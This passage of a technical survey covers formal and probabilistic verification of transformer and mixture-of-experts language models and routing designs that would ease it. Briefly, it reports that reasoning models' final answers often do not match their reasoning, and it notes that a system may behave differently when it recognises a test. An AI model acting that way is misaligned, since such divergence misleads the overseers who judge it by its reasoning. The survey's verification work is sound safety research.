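A slope of 0 gives the older bound, 2q, and a slope of 1 gives the symmetric bound, 2k. A slope of ½ gives q + k, which reduces the largest error from 4 to 2. The best slope depends on the property, so one version of their method, BuFFeT, searches for it with gradient methods. They compared BuFFeT with the 2020 method on ten sentiment classifiers, running 140 robustness checks on each. The most complex classifier was TinyBERT, a compressed language model. BuFFeT was more precise on most of the 1,400 checks but took longer to run.

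Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, interpolate directly between existing planes, which produces the same kind of adjustable bound. Both their methods outperformed a bound that researchers had considered optimal because it has the smallest average gap. Minimising the average gap is the wrong goal if a proof fails at one particular corner. The advantage of the adjustable bounds grew with network depth, and they made it possible to prove many properties that earlier methods could not.

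### Zonotopes

Planes bound each operation in terms of its inputs. A zonotope instead represents how values throughout the network depend on shared sources of variation. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) defines it as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a variable β between −1 and 1. The result is a polytope symmetric about its centre.

The shared variables preserve cancellations. In the earlier example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a network computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and then adds them. A zonotope represents the two results as β₁ + β₂ and β₁ − β₂, whose sum is 2β₁. The zonotope therefore gives the correct upper limit of 2, while interval propagation gives 4.

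A zonotope can pass through any affine layer without error. For a nonlinear layer, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes, the verifier uses a linear approximation and adds an interval that covers the approximation error. A product works like this:

(1 + 0.1β₁)(4 + 0.1β₂) = 4 + 0.4β₁ + 0.1β₂ + 0.01β₁β₂.

The β₁β₂ term is not linear, so the verifier replaces the product with a new variable β₃. The error is only 0.01, but the verifier must now track three variables instead of two. With millions of products, it has to merge old variables to save memory, and each merger discards some of the dependencies between values that made the zonotope accurate.

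*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov et al., 2021) introduced DeepT, a transformer verifier based on this idea. DeepT extends zonotopes to input sets that limit the total size of a change, as well as sets that limit each coordinate separately.

Errors still add up because the verifier bounds one operation at a time. Ataei shows that such methods assume the worst second-order error in every operation at once, though no single input may cause all of them. He instead treats a whole attention head as one optimisation problem, which preserves the dependence between the attention weights and the values they multiply. Halving the perturbation quarters the error of his bound but only halves the error of interval bounds. On every head of GPT-2 small, his bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. His input sets consist of normalised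 vectors, so the result does not cover the normalisation step or the build-up of error across layers.

### Splitting curves

Branch and bound also works on attention, but each split achieves less. A verifier can split the range of a score, or of one factor in a product, and bound each half separately. As with the products in sgatlin, each split reduces the error without eliminating it, so the search is guaranteed to finish only if the property holds or fails by some margin.

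The curved operations in attention probably help explain why α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 vision transformer queries undecided in the 2026 competition. Handling the feedforward layers exactly would not have removed those operations.

### How large a model verifiers can handle

The published results cover very different problems:

| Work | Largest model | What can change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
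| Liu and colleagues | TinyBERT classifier | Embeddings of chosen words | More precise than the 2020 method on most of 1,400 checks |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | Small image classifiers | Each pixel, by up to 0.03 | 77.8% of images certified (zeros and ones) |
| Ataei | Single heads of GPT-2 small | Normalised token vectors | Bounds 4 to 20 times tighter than CROWN's |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | Embeddings, by up to 0.002 | 40% of 50 prompts certified |

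The largest whole language models that have been verified deterministically are about the size of GPT-2 small. The verified property is that the most likely next token stays the same when the embeddings move very slightly. Zhang and colleagues checked this against all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, using zonotopes built from the model's derivatives.

Even the 40% figure is not strictly proved, because it relies on a sampled error term, doubled for safety. Multiplying the term by 1.5 instead raised the certified share to 54% but let some false certificates through in tests. The 14-point difference shows how much the headline result depends on a multiplier that nobody has proved to be large enough.

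GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a routed model of moderate size, has about 240 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

Memory is one practical barrier. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that standard bound-propagation tools keep all the weights and relaxation coefficients on a single GPU. They spread these matrices over several GPUs with techniques from large-model training. Adding GPUs lets a verifier handle a larger network but does not tighten the bounds.

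Most verifiers for transformers also assume that the perturbed prompt has the same number of tokens as the original. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, remove this restriction for decoder-only transformers, the type that generates text. An inserted word shifts the position of everything after it, so their verifier has to track positions. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, instead reduces the problem by extracting the part of a model that performs one task and checking it over a finite set of inputs.

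### Removing the division

Normalisation is the easiest of these operations to replace. If a developer fixes the divisor at a typical value, the step becomes affine, and a verifier can merge it into the next linear map. Developers can make this change after training, then briefly retrain the model so that it adapts.

Replacing normalisation with constant divisors removes a limit on the size of the model's vectors that the verifier could also use. In GPT-2 small, normalisation limits every entry to a magnitude of about 27.7 before the learned scale and shift, whatever the input. Typical entries are around 1, so this limit is loose, but it stops the verifier's ranges from growing indefinitely. With constant divisors, a wide range in one layer can become wider in the next.

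### Sparsemax and linear attention

Sparsemax replaces the exponentials with subtraction. It subtracts the same threshold from every score, sets negative results to zero, and chooses the threshold so that the remaining weights add up to 1. For scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.55 and the weights are 0.65, 0.35 and 0.

Once the set of positive sparsemax weights is fixed, every weight is an affine function of the scores. Sparsemax is therefore a router that selects a variable number of tokens, and its output stays continuous when the selection changes. Ataei notes that mixed-integer programming finds the exact worst case for this kind of attention. The verifier must still handle products, because the scores are quadratic in the token vectors and multiplying the weights by the values makes the output cubic.

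Any nonempty set of the available tokens can have positive weights, so a 100-token prompt in a model shaped like GPT-2 small allows up to about 2^727,000 cases. The model also loses some training signal, because a small change in the score of a token with zero weight does not affect the output.

Linear attention uses the scores themselves as weights:

output = (zᵢ · Mz₁)Nz₁ + … + (zᵢ · Mzᵢ)Nzᵢ.

Linear attention removes the softmax without adding any selections to enumerate. A verifier needs only its methods for handling products, which are accurate when the input set is small. But the output is again cubic, and the degrees of successive blocks multiply. A block that combined linear attention with a quadratic layer such as sgatlin would multiply the degree by six. Fourteen such blocks would compute a polynomial of degree 6¹⁴, or about 78 billion, even without normalisation. Some versions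 also divide by the sum of the weights, which brings back a ratio.

The model loses precise recall. Each head can summarise all earlier tokens in one matrix, the sum of every value multiplied by its key, and this matrix does not grow with the prompt. If each key has 64 numbers, at most 64 keys can be perpendicular to one another. With more keys than that, looking up one token also retrieves parts of others.

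### Recurrent layers

Some models replace attention with a recurrence, which updates a fixed-size state at every token:

new state = a × old state + u,

where a and u depend on the current token and its neighbours. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, asked when simple interval bounds stay useful over a prompt of any length. If every entry of the state has its own decay factor a between 0 and 1, as in the Mamba architecture, the recurrence adds no looseness beyond that already in the ranges for a and u. If the update rotates the state, the bounds can diverge although the true state shrinks, because a rotated box needs a larger box around it at every step.

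They used this to certify small film-review classifiers against synonym substitutions. The certificate covers a review preceded by any number of copies of a block of neutral text, with synonyms allowed in every copy. They could not certify any review against synonyms for ordinarily trained models. When they included the certificate in the training objective, one recurrent design reached 83.7% accuracy, and 72.2% of the reviews received a certificate. In similar models, the calculation takes under a second per review, regardless of the number of copies.

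These models have only two layers, with vectors of 64 numbers. To obtain their guarantees, Xie and Alanwar set a minimum rate at which the state decays, and after 4,096 further words the certified models retained no detectable trace of the review. The same training worked less well for Mamba, whose accuracy fell below 78% in two of three runs. A language model that has to use information from thousands of tokens earlier would need a state that decays more slowly, which is harder to certify.

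### Hard attention as another router

In hard attention, each head copies the value of the highest-scoring token, so it is a top-1 router whose experts are the earlier positions. Once the verifier fixes which token each head selects, the head's output is linear in its input vectors, and the verifier no longer has to handle the softmax or the product of attention weights and values.

Position t can select any of t tokens, so one head has 1 × 2 × 3 × … × T = T! selection patterns for a context of T tokens. A model with L layers and H heads per layer has up to

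(T!)^(L × H)

patterns. For a model shaped like GPT-2 small, this is about 2^75,600 with 100 tokens, more than the roughly 2^68,000 routing patterns that DeepSeek-V2-Lite allows for a prompt of that length. The exponent grows faster than the prompt. With 1,000 tokens it is about 1.2 million, or 16 times as large.

A more serious problem is that the boundaries between selections are curved. An expert router compares scores that are linear in one vector, whereas attention multiplies two vectors that can both vary. Token j beats token m when

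zᵢ · M(zⱼ − zₘ) > 0.

If each vector were a single number and M were positive, this would hold when the query and the difference between the keys are both positive or both negative. Those two regions touch only at a point, so no single linear program can cover exactly the inputs that produce the selection. With hard attention, linear experts, constant gates and constant divisors, every operation would be linear for a fixed pattern, but the set of inputs sharing that pattern would still have quadratic boundaries.

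For a small input set, the verifier may be able to avoid the boundaries where the selected token changes. If one token's lowest possible score exceeds every other token's highest, the selection is fixed and the head is linear over the whole set. Otherwise, the verifier can check the possible values of every token that might be selected. This ignores the conditions under which each token is selected, so the bound is sound but may be loose.

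With hard attention, the model can no longer average several tokens, and its output jumps when a different token gets the highest score. Training is also harder, because small changes in the scores usually don't affect the output. One way to make the boundaries between attention patterns flat is to have each query depend only on its position in the text. The scores would then be linear in the key vectors, and a single linear program could check each pattern, but a head could no longer adapt its query to the current word.

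## Which safety properties become checkable

Attention and normalisation are hard to verify only when their inputs vary. For a fixed prompt, every attention weight is an ordinary number that a single run of the model computes. Some properties are therefore already checkable on any architecture, while others would stay out of reach even if every layer were linear. The difference depends on how much a proof has to cover:

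| Property | What a proof has to cover |
|---|---|
| One decision withstands small changes to an internal vector | One prompt and a small box of vectors |
| The model agrees with a reference program | Every prompt on a finite list |
| An output stays within a bound in one routing cell | Every vector in one polyhedron |
| The router never selects a given expert | Every input in a set, across all its routing cells |
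| Changing words does not change the decision | Up to V^m prompts, for m free positions and a vocabulary of V tokens |
| Whole responses pass a test | Up to V^L responses of L tokens for each prompt |

Suppose a language model screens the commands that users send to a file server and answers each with "allow" or "deny".

### Single decisions, lists and cells

The least demanding property is that one decision withstands small changes to the model's final internal vector. If r is that vector for the command "delete the audit log", the property is

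score of "deny" at r + η > score of "allow" at r + η, for every η whose entries are at most ε in size.

No router comes after this point, so the routing cannot change. If the model also has no final normalisation, both scores are linear in η, and the worst-case formula for a box gives the exact certified radius. A proof would guarantee that small rounding errors in the final vector cannot turn "deny" into "allow". Changes at an earlier layer are harder to cover, because the verifier must prove that every later selection stays the same and then bound the attention in between.

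Agreement with a reference program has the form

d(x) = P(x) for every prompt x in D.

Here d(x) is the model's choice between "allow" and "deny", P is a program that applies the company's written access rules, and D is a finite list of commands. If D is short enough to test in full, the tests amount to a proof, provided that the verifier computes exactly or bounds the rounding errors. Routed layers offer no advantage in that case, because one run of any model is enough to check each command.

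Conditional linearity matters more when inputs vary continuously. A bound within one routing cell has the form

c · x + d > 0 for every x in both B and C,

where B is a bounded input set, C is a routing cell, and c · x + d is the amount by which "deny" outscores "allow". In a strictly conditionally linear network, one linear program decides this. It could prove that "deny" wins for every small displacement of a forbidden command's embeddings that leaves the selected experts unchanged. Displacements that change an expert need their own proof, and in a transformer the verifier also has to bound the attention over the cell.

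### Unused experts

A verifier could also prove something about the routing itself, namely that

expert e is not selected at x, for every x in X.

Suppose a developer has trained a model so that one expert holds most of its information about making pathogens. If X is a set of routine medical questions, the proof guarantees that the model answers them without using this expert.

With top-1 routing and linear scores, the inputs that select e form a single cell, so one linear program can check whether that cell intersects X. With top-k routing, the test for undecided experts applies. For 64 experts and k = 6, the verifier bounds the 63 gaps between the other experts' scores and e's. If at least six gaps stay positive throughout X, e is never selected there. If fewer do, the result is inconclusive, because different experts may outscore e at different inputs. A mixed-integer solver could then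 determine whether any input in X selects e. These methods are exact only if no attention, normalisation or other routed layer comes first. No one appears to have published such a proof for a language model.

The developer could get the same guarantee by disabling the expert for those users. The proof would also show that disabling it leaves every answer in X unchanged. Neither the proof nor disabling the expert guarantees that the rest of the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, since a model can have several mechanisms for the same ability. When Somani removed the two attention heads he had identified as choosing closing quotation marks in a GPT-2-sized model, the model still produced the right mark for 1,256 of 1,280 prompts.

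### Reworded prompts

A user might write "erase the access history" instead of "delete the audit log". To cover this, the property has to be

d(x) = "deny" for every prompt x that the permitted substitutions can produce.

If each of m positions in a prompt can hold any of V tokens, there are V^m possible prompts. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, two free positions give 2.5 billion prompts and three give 1.3 × 10¹⁴. At 1,000 prompts per second, checking them all would take about a month for two positions and 4,000 years for three. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier with only black-box access must check every prompt in the worst case, because any prompt it skips could violate the property.

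A verifier with access to the weights could instead enclose all the permitted embeddings in one box and bound the output over it. This box would be far larger than those that Zhang and colleagues certified in GPT-2. It would also contain every blend of the permitted embeddings, and some blends can activate selections of experts that no real prompt activates. The verifier would have to consider those selections too. Linear experts make each selection easier to check, but they do not eliminate the extra ones.

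The property may also be false. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, replaced "player" in "The player won because" with near-synonyms and calculated how likely each model was to continue with male terms. The probability was much higher after "athlete" and "champ" than after "contestant" and "jock".

### A verified circuit in a GPT-2-sized model

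Somani has come closest to proving properties of this kind for part of a language model. He verified a circuit for choosing a single or double closing quotation mark to match the opening one. The circuit consists of a few of the model's components and the connections (edges) between them, with every other connection set to zero.

He began by making the model easier to verify. He trained a network the size of GPT-2 small with sparsemax attention and LeakyReLU activations. A LeakyReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so it is linear on each side of zero. He then replaced all 25 normalisation layers with fixed rescaling, one after another, over 5,000 further training steps. This raised the average prediction loss by only 0.0087, or about 0.9% in perplexity. Together, all these changes raised perplexity by about 7% compared with an ordinary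 GPT-2 that he trained in the same way.

He then looked for small circuits that already worked, but this failed. In each of three rounds, he selected circuits using one set of prompts and tested them on fresh ones. The circuits for quotation marks got all 256 fresh prompts right in each of the first two rounds, but in the third a 17-edge circuit missed one of 512. On the related task of choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket, the circuits got 247 of 256 right and then 255 of 256. A bracket circuit finally got all 512 prompts right, but it had 340 edges and used all 144 of the model's attention heads.

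Somani therefore built a circuit instead. He replaced two attention heads with short programs that choose which tokens to read from the tokens' identities and positions alone. When he retrained the whole model around these programs, it learned to work without them, and deleting both left its choices unchanged. In the final version he froze every other weight and trained only the linear maps through which the program heads read and write. Deleting the heads also deletes everything this training changed, so the training cannot have created a new way around them. One of the two heads then proved unnecessary, which left a circuit with three edges:

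embedding → first feedforward layer → program head → output scores.

He verified four properties of this circuit on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, half for each type of quotation mark:

- It makes the same choice as a reference program on every prompt.
- Changes to irrelevant content, within the list, never alter its choice.
- Each edge is necessary, since removing any of the three produces the wrong answer on 640 prompts.
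- The choice survives any change of up to 0.01 in each entry of the final vector. The smallest certified radius was 0.01515 and the median was 0.0226.

The whole check took 66.61 seconds. An earlier attempt turned the circuit into one large formula for a solver, and just building the formula for a single prompt took about 494 seconds.

The check was fast because the verifier had nothing to search. A concrete prompt fixes which tokens the program head reads and the sign of every LeakyReLU input, which the verifier computes in exact fractions. The circuit then multiplies out to a single affine function of the change to the final vector, and a formula gives the certified radius.

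The same folding would work for a routed model, because a concrete prompt also fixes which experts are selected. But the changes to the final vector come after the attention and activation functions, so the proof never covers a region where a branch could switch. The proof therefore demonstrates the first two kinds of property in the table and a limited form of the fifth, on listed prompts. It does not test whether a verifier could handle a whole routing cell.

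Somani's proof concerns a circuit that he constructed and calibrated, and he does not claim that the original model closes quotations in this way. Even in the modified model, the program heads change the outcome for only 24 of the 1,280 prompts, because other parts of the network get the rest right without them. The proof covers only these 1,280 prompts, and a solver found a short artificial prompt outside the list on which the circuit fails. The proof also compares only the two quotation marks, so another token could outscore both. Somani has no verified circuit of this size for brackets. Together, the modifications raised perplexity about 11% above that of the ordinary GPT-2.

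### Bounds on whole responses

The softmax gives every token some probability, so a model that samples from its full vocabulary can in principle write any text of the permitted length. "The model never writes insecure code" is then false for practically every model. A more useful property sets a limit on the probability:

the response to prompt p passes the test Φ with probability at least τ,

where Φ is a program that reads a finished response and returns "pass" or "fail". A length limit keeps this question decidable, unlike the corresponding question about unlimited generation, but a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens still allows about 10¹⁵⁰ responses of 32 tokens.

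Gross and colleagues make the problem smaller by following only the most likely continuations. They build a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, in which each state is a partial text. A standard model checker then computes the probability of reaching a state with a given feature. For "The player won because", they followed Mistral-7B's continuations for five tokens. At each step they kept the most likely tokens until these covered 80% of the probability, up to a maximum of 15 tokens. The chain had about 255,000 states, and building and checking it took more than 13 hours. The probability of a male term was 3.65%, compared with 0.3% for a female one.

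These numbers are exact for the chain, which is a truncated version of the model. If every step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps keep 33%, so a result of zero does not prove that the model cannot produce the feature. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) applies the same technique to models that write engineering plans. It checks each input separately and reports what share of the inputs meets the specification.

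Ordinary sampling can also bound a probability, with a stated confidence. If 1,000 sampled responses to a prompt are all harmless, we can be 99% confident that the probability of harm is below about 0.5%, but it could still be zero or one in a thousand. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) instead search for harmful responses. They compare the model's internal vectors on harmful and harmless answers and use the difference to steer the search towards harmful branches. They then add up the original model's probabilities for the harmful responses they find. Because this total can never exceed the true probability of harm, even if the steering works badly, it can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

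In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compute upper and lower bounds on the probability that a response passes the test, using a form of branch and bound. Their verifier keeps a tree of partial responses and always works on the most probable unresolved one. It runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token if that response is unfinished, and applies the test if it is finished. If responses with a total probability of 0.7 have passed, 0.2 have failed and 0.1 are unresolved, the probability of passing is between 0.7 and 0.8. The bounds are valid whenever the verifier stops, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search order resolves all responses above a given probability in fewer runs of the model.

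They tested five models on 300 prompts per task, most of them combinations of an ordinary benchmark request with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. A prompt is "risky" if the response passes with a probability below 0.9 and "safe" otherwise:

| Model | Secure code: risky / safe / undecided | Non-toxic text: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
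| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

On the toxicity task, the verifier found up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. It took about two minutes per prompt, for responses of at most 32 tokens.

The verifier uses only next-token probabilities, so it handled Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, as easily as the others. Conditional linearity therefore does not help this method, whose main limitation is that the number of probable responses grows quickly with their length. The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time and is subject to any rounding errors in the model's probabilities.

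To cover more prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues draw them at random from a defined collection and give a statistical bound on the share that are risky. In one test they asked models for people's email addresses, and a response failed if it contained an address from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. For every model, at least 42% of the prompts in the collection were risky, with 95% confidence.

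The study also checked whether the final answers of two reasoning models match the reasoning that comes before them. This matters for safety because people often judge such models by reading their reasoning. Among chains of reasoning that contained a secure draft of the code, 22% in one model and 49% in the other led to a risky prompt for the final answer. On the toxicity task, the figures for chains that contained a decision to refuse were 5.8% and 3.0%.

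Another approach replaces the model with an automaton, a simpler machine for which verification algorithms already exist. Agarwal and colleagues describe how to convert a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton, which reads a text one token at a time and assigns it a number. The conversion uses a table with a row and a column for every text up to a chosen length. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a length of two tokens already requires 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues describe the table's exponential growth as a fundamental obstacle, and they have not run the method on a real transformer. A proof about the automaton would apply to the transformer only within a proven error bound.

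### The specification problem

Every one of these proofs needs an exact definition of failure. For "never helps with a harmful request", the formal statement would look like this:

for every request x in H, the response to x is not in A(x),

where H is the set of harmful requests and A(x) is the set of responses that help with x. Nobody has an agreed definition of either set in terms of token sequences. A question about which common medicines are dangerous together may come from a nurse or from a poisoner, in exactly the same words. Help can also be partial, or spread over several conversations that each look innocent.

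Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so each of their guarantees is relative to a chosen test. In the toxicity experiments, a response fails if a trained classifier scores it, or any opening part of it, at 0.5 or higher. A "safe" result therefore means the classifier would probably approve the response. If the classifier misses a veiled threat, the proof is still valid even though the response is threatening. Ordinary benchmarks have the same weakness, as Wadhwa and colleagues point out, though the word "certified" may lead people to expect more.

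*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) determines which output rules a filter can enforce perfectly, blocking every forbidden text and passing every permitted one. If a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the rule. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned phrases, but not for rules about whether a program will ever perform a harmful action or rules that forbid every false statement of arithmetic. When no algorithm can decide this, any filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

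This result is less restrictive in practice than it may seem. Real models have a length limit and therefore finitely many possible outputs, so a perfect filter exists in principle for any precisely defined rule. Amer and colleagues also prove nothing about how often a filter must err in normal use. For rules about harm, the lack of a precise definition is a larger obstacle than this result.

Actions are easier to specify than meanings. If software can observe every action an AI agent attempts and block it in time, it can perfectly enforce a ban on a list of actions. For example, a file server could refuse every request to delete the audit log, whatever the language model outputs, without any proof about the model. Verifying the network is therefore often least necessary for the properties that are easiest to specify. Models with public weights are an exception because users can run them without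 any external filter. Wadhwa and colleagues give this as a reason to verify the model itself.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the specifications in earlier verification work, such as small perturbations and lists of word changes, as toy examples, and introduces a programming language for writing more realistic ones. A Lumos specification defines a graph of related scenarios and a random procedure for turning parts of the graph into prompts. In one example, the graph links harmful questions with similar meanings, and a path through it becomes a multi-turn conversation. The system samples many conversations and calculates a confidence interval for the probability of a harmful response.

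One study found with high confidence that the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave safe responses at most 10% of the time in driving scenarios that involve a right turn in the rain. This is useful evidence of a failure, but a high rate of safe responses would be less conclusive, because the guarantee covers only prompts drawn from the specified distribution and an attacker can choose others.

### The debate over guaranteed safety

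*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should aim for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. It treats tests as inadequate when an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, or when a system may recognise a test and behave differently. A proof over all inputs would cover both cases.

Their framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Conditional linearity could make verification easier, but it does not help with the other two components. We can check which expert a router selects without a world model, but a proof that a model's advice will never cause an epidemic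 would depend almost entirely on one.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes Andrew Dickson's and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's critiques of this programme as the two most substantive. One objection is that a proof applies to a mathematical description and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal tools to verify the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but that proof did not guarantee a safe landing, because a sensor could have failed or the atmosphere could have differed from the engineers' model.

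Another objection is that the most serious harms are too complicated to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a model that predicts its effects on the human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered only 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals for such proofs require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". AI could speed up that progress, but the model would have to exist before anyone could rely on the proof.

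Defenders reply that the critics are attacking a stronger claim than the framework makes. Agustin Martinez Suñe points out that a specification can limit the probability of harm instead of promising a failure rate of zero. This makes the goal more realistic, but the probability still comes from the world model. If that model leaves out a way for a virus to spread, the real probability of harm may be far higher than a proven limit of one in a million.

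*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also presents the approach as a way to use systems that may be too good at exploiting human psychology for people to interact with directly. A commenter on the reply asked how anyone would specify that an AI does not exploit human psychology, or build a mathematical model that safely covers all the ways people might react. For a chatbot, this objection seems decisive at present. It is weaker for a system that only produces outputs a program can check completely, such as proofs or schedules, but this restriction excludes much of what people use language models for.

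Another commenter called specifying and verifying non-trivial safety properties "risible", and added that a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor the system in operation. The second point is weaker because a guarantee holds only while the model's assumptions about the world are true, and monitoring can detect when they stop being true.

The two sides agree most about software. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write formally verified programs, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. One participant in the discussion who considers much of the programme premature still thinks this could substantially improve software security. Many security properties, such as which user may read which file, have precise definitions, and conventional programs are far easier to verify than neural networks. In the file server example, the most practical proof might therefore cover the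 access-control code around the language model, which limits the damage when the model gives a wrong answer.

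## Design choices that would leave fewer routing patterns to check

Choosing 6 of 64 experts in each of 27 layers allows about 2^706 routing patterns per token. A designer can lower this number by having the router choose fewer experts at once or choose less often. The table shows the effect of some simple changes.

| Design | Calculation | Patterns per token |
|---|---|---|
| Six of 64 experts, chosen separately in 27 layers | 74,974,368^27 | 2^706 |
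| Two of 64 experts | 2,016^27 | 2^296 |
| Two of 16 experts | 120^27 | 2^186 |
| One of 64 experts | 64^27 | 2^162 |
| Six of 64, one decision per block of eight layers | 74,974,368^4 | 2^105 |
| Six of 64, one decision for the whole model | 74,974,368 | 2^26 |
| One of 500 permitted paths through the model | 500 | 2^9 |
| Experts assigned by token identity | 1 | 1 |

Researchers have tried several of these designs, usually to improve or stabilize training, and have measured how much they reduce prediction quality. Nobody appears to have run a verifier on any of them, so their benefits for verification are still hypothetical.

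### Routing by token identity

In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) removed the learned router. Before training, they built a table that assigns every token in the vocabulary to an expert. They usually balanced the table by giving the most frequent tokens to the emptiest experts. The model chooses the expert by looking up the token in this table and ignores the token's vector.

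If the router selects experts by token identity, the prompt alone fixes every selection. The token "France" goes to the same expert in a given layer whatever the context, and moving its embedding slightly does not change which token it is. A property about small embedding changes therefore involves only one routing pattern, so there are no routing margins to test and no jumps between patterns. The program-controlled attention heads in Somani's verified circuit apply the same principle to attention.

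If routing depends only on each token's identity, replacing words changes the routing only at those positions, whereas a learned router may also send neighbouring tokens to different experts. If three positions each allow ten words, there are at most 1,000 routing patterns, whatever the model's depth. There are also only 1,000 possible prompts, so it is simpler to run the model on each one unless the embeddings can vary too.

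Token routing worked surprisingly well in small models. Roller and colleagues compared it with the Switch Transformer, which has a learned top-1 router, on a collection of Reddit discussions:

| Routed layers and experts | Learned router, test perplexity | Token routing, test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, 64 experts | 23.73 | 23.23 |
| One layer, 128 experts | 23.58 | 22.95 |
| Five layers, 16 experts each | 22.93 | 23.27 |

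A dense model with the same compute scored 24.96. The learned router also did better on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 268,000 words. *MoRE* (Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà, 2026) cites two later studies in which fixed assignment performed worse than learned routing at scale.

The experts in these experiments contained ReLUs. With linear experts, token routing would give up much more, because each feedforward layer would apply one fixed linear map per token whatever the context, whereas sgatlin's selection and gate weights respond to context. Attention and normalisation would have to do all the nonlinear processing of context.

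An experiment in *STEM* (Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much accuracy such a change might lose. They replaced the linear map that feeds the Swish function in a SwiGLU layer with a vector that the model looks up by token, which made the layer linear in its input vector for any given token. They did this in a third of the feedforward layers of a model with a 350-million-parameter architecture. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 49.1%, compared with 49.7% for the dense model, even though the lookup tables tripled the total number of parameters.

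The loss is small, but two thirds of the feedforward layers kept their activation functions. Nobody seems to have tried this version throughout a model. The version Sadhukhan and colleagues recommend replaces the other map and scored 50.9%. It keeps the Swish units, but a verifier would no longer have to bound a product of two varying quantities in each one. *MeKi* (2026) also stores a vector per token in every layer, but it adds an input-dependent projection and normalises the sum, which leaves a nonlinear step to bound.

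### One decision for several layers

Several consecutive layers can also share one routing decision. Gu and colleagues tested this in their 24-layer model. Making one decision for every eight layers raised perplexity from 12.91 to 13.34, or about 3%, but barely changed average benchmark accuracy (47.7% compared with 47.5%). Roller and colleagues found a similar increase in perplexity for token routing, from 23.27 to 23.81, when they used the same table in all five routed layers instead of a different one in each.

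Another design shares the router's weights across layers. Each layer applies them to its own version of the token's vector, so the choices can still differ. With weights shared across blocks of four layers, perplexity fell to 12.29, lower than with separate routers, and consecutive layers made matching choices 86% of the time instead of 62%. But the upper limit on patterns remains 2^706, because nothing forces the choices to match. In *Omni-Router*, Gu, Likhomanenko and Jaitly (2025) used one set of router weights for all the layers of a speech recogniser and reduced word errors by 8.2% compared with separate routers. In one pair of neighbouring layers, about 16% of the choices still differed.

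Designers would have to build in this sharing from the start. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that directly averaging or sharing router weights strongly degrades a model, and that errors build up quickly when the model repeatedly skips routers.

The largest reduction came from limiting the paths directly. After 5,000 of 400,000 training steps, Gu and colleagues listed the most frequent paths in a model with shared router weights and permitted only those for the rest of training. Average accuracy was 46.2% with 10 paths, 48.2% with 100 and 48.9% with 500, compared with 48.7% without a limit. One possible reason the 500-path limit did not lower average accuracy is that training cannot make good use of as many paths as an unlimited model allows. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes the combinatorial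 growth of the routing space as one obstacle in pretraining.

Checking 500 cases per token would be far easier than checking 2^706. However, these paths record only the top-scoring of the four active experts in each layer, so 500 paths may correspond to more than 500 full routing patterns. Even at 500 cases per token, a 100-token prompt would allow 500^100, or about 2^897, combinations. A proof would be practical only if the input set left most tokens with a single path.

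### Fewer experts, narrow routers and trees

Top-1 routing reduces the number of routing patterns from 2^706 to 2^162, but it can lower accuracy. Gu and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 50.0% with two active experts and about 45.7% with one, and they attribute the drop to unstable training and limited capacity. Two active experts may be a better compromise, with 2^296 patterns for 64 experts or 2^186 for 16.

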